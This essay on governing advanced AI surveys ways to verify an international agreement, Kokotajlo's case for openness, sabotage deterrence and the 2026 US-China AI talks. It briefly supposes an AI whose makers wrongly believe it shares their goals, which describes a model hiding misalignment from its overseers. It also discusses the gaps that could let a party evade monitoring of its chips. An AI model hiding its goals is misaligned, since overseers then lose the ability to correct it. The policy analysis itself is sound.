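| Registered chips and inspected data centers | Possible now, with permission | Chips left out of the first declaration |
| Location checks on chips | Needs added or new hardware that resists tampering | What a chip is doing |
| Repeating declared work | Needs a data center both sides trust | Work on undeclared chips |
| Secure processors beside chips | One version was under two years away, by a 2024 estimate | Work on chips without them |
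| Limits on data leaving a group of chips | Needs small changes to existing technology | AI research by models that are already trained |
| Protected model tests | Basic versions close in 2024, but perhaps not secure against states | A stronger model that nobody submits |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possible now, with long precedent | What staff don't know or won't tell |

Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart surveyed in 2024 needed years of research before they could be used. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. But under the transparency-security trade-off, giving more access also increases the security risk, so governments would have to reveal more under a hurried agreement than under a well-prepared one.

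### Kokotajlo's change of mind

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues for far more openness. He guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after it first appears internally. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen that delay, partly because they would fear a public backlash and rivals racing harder. A few dozen people would then decide whether the AI was trustworthy. They would probably bring in the White House, which would treat any whistleblower as a traitor. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is an AI whose makers wrongly believe it shares their goals. He thinks even success would give a tiny group unprecedented power.

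He used to oppose openness because he thought announcing milestones would intensify the race. He now believes rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will learn what is happening, through spying, even if the American public does not.

Stalin's government knew a great deal about the Manhattan Project but kept its own project small until Hiroshima. This supports Kokotajlo's point about spying but weakens his conclusion about racing. OpenAI's rapid effort on the Navier–Stokes problem also suggests that even a company already working at full speed can redirect its people when it hears of a rival's progress. But Kokotajlo's main concern is the quality of decisions inside the project. If he is right that a few dozen people would probably miss a dangerous flaw, openness could be worthwhile even if it sped rivals up somewhat.

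He proposes that once a company's models reach a set score, it should publish its best internal results on every important capability, along with its argument that the models are safe. It should also let employees criticize that argument in public and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it uses internally. He doesn't want companies to publish the models' weights.

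The published results would show rivals the size of the internal capability gap, although they would have to trust the company to report its best model. Wide access would make the figure easier to check, but competitors could train their own models on the model's answers. If ten thousand researchers had access and one in a thousand passed answers on, the company would have ten leaks. Kokotajlo accepts that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, and says he isn't confident in the details.

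### Theft and sabotage

The case for secrecy is strongest for weights and methods, which rivals could quickly put to use. Even Kokotajlo, one of the strongest advocates of openness, agrees that the weights should stay secret. Secrecy might also reduce the need for a treaty. Scher and Thiergart note that if export controls and very strong security preserved the American lead, Washington could control the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least for a while. But this doesn't justify hiding everything, since a chip count or a safety report would give a thief very little.

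If rivals can see a project, they can also threaten it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state making an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect rivals to sabotage it, starting with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and perhaps ending with strikes on its data centers. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction and compare it to nuclear deterrence. In their view, the threat of sabotage keeps the peace by giving states less reason to make such a bid. The threat works only if rivals can see what a project is doing, so the three favor more transparency between the powers.

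A project's owner might refuse inspections because the information they reveal could help an attacker. A list of data centers would add little to this danger, since analysts already find many of them in satellite images. Revealing which building holds the decisive training run, and when the run will finish, would add much more.

If rivals are prepared to attack, secrecy could lead them to overestimate a harmless project and strike it. Openness would help prevent that mistake, but it could also bring an attack on a project that was close to success. A country that is behind therefore has more to gain from inspections than one that is about to win. A leader that suddenly stopped allowing inspections would alarm its rivals.

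### How a leader could show restraint

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University apply the theory of costly signals to AI. A government or company can make a public promise that it would be embarrassed to break, spend heavily on testing facilities at the start, or take on a continuing burden, such as regular accounting for its chips. One example is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. They read this as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid a rush to cut corners.

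A leading project can show that it isn't racing only by giving up something it would need to race. The delay probably lost Anthropic some customers, but it couldn't show that the company had slowed its research. Withholding Model 2 from the public couldn't show this either, since Anthropic's own staff were using it heavily at the time.

Sealing chips into small groups might reassure rivals. A company that mainly wants to sell its models' answers would lose little by sealing half its chips, while one planning an enormous training run would lose half its training capacity. Kydd's model of reassurance requires that a hostile state give up more through restraint than a benign one does. Rivals could inspect the connections between chips, and if removing the seals took a month, they would have up to a month's warning. But the signal would weaken as AI took over more research, because sealed chips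 could still run AI researchers.

### What the United States and China agreed

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. According to Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), they also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House statement quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls the subject "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

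On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterward that the two had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump said they would do "some joint guardrails", as quoted in jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

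China's official account of the meeting is vaguer and doesn't mention military decisions. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither that account nor Bessent's remarks to CNBC mention exchanging chip counts, test scores or information about unreleased models, or even the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had predicted.

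The military promise limits how AI is used, so it is very hard to check. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the promise will work. Neither government learns from it how far the other's laboratories have got. Exchanging testing methods would not reveal this either, but if both countries used the same tests, each would find the other's scores easier to believe.

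The incident channel could carry useful information, but only after something had gone wrong. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't say who would staff the channel. Governments may also hesitate to use it. In Ding's model, a confidential channel encouraged warnings because competitors couldn't see who had sent them. Here, the competitor receives the warning and may learn from it what the sender's AI models can do.

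Each government would learn much more from a chip registry, but China has a particular reason to refuse one. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. If China registered its chips honestly, it would have to include smuggled ones, and Washington would learn where its controls were failing.
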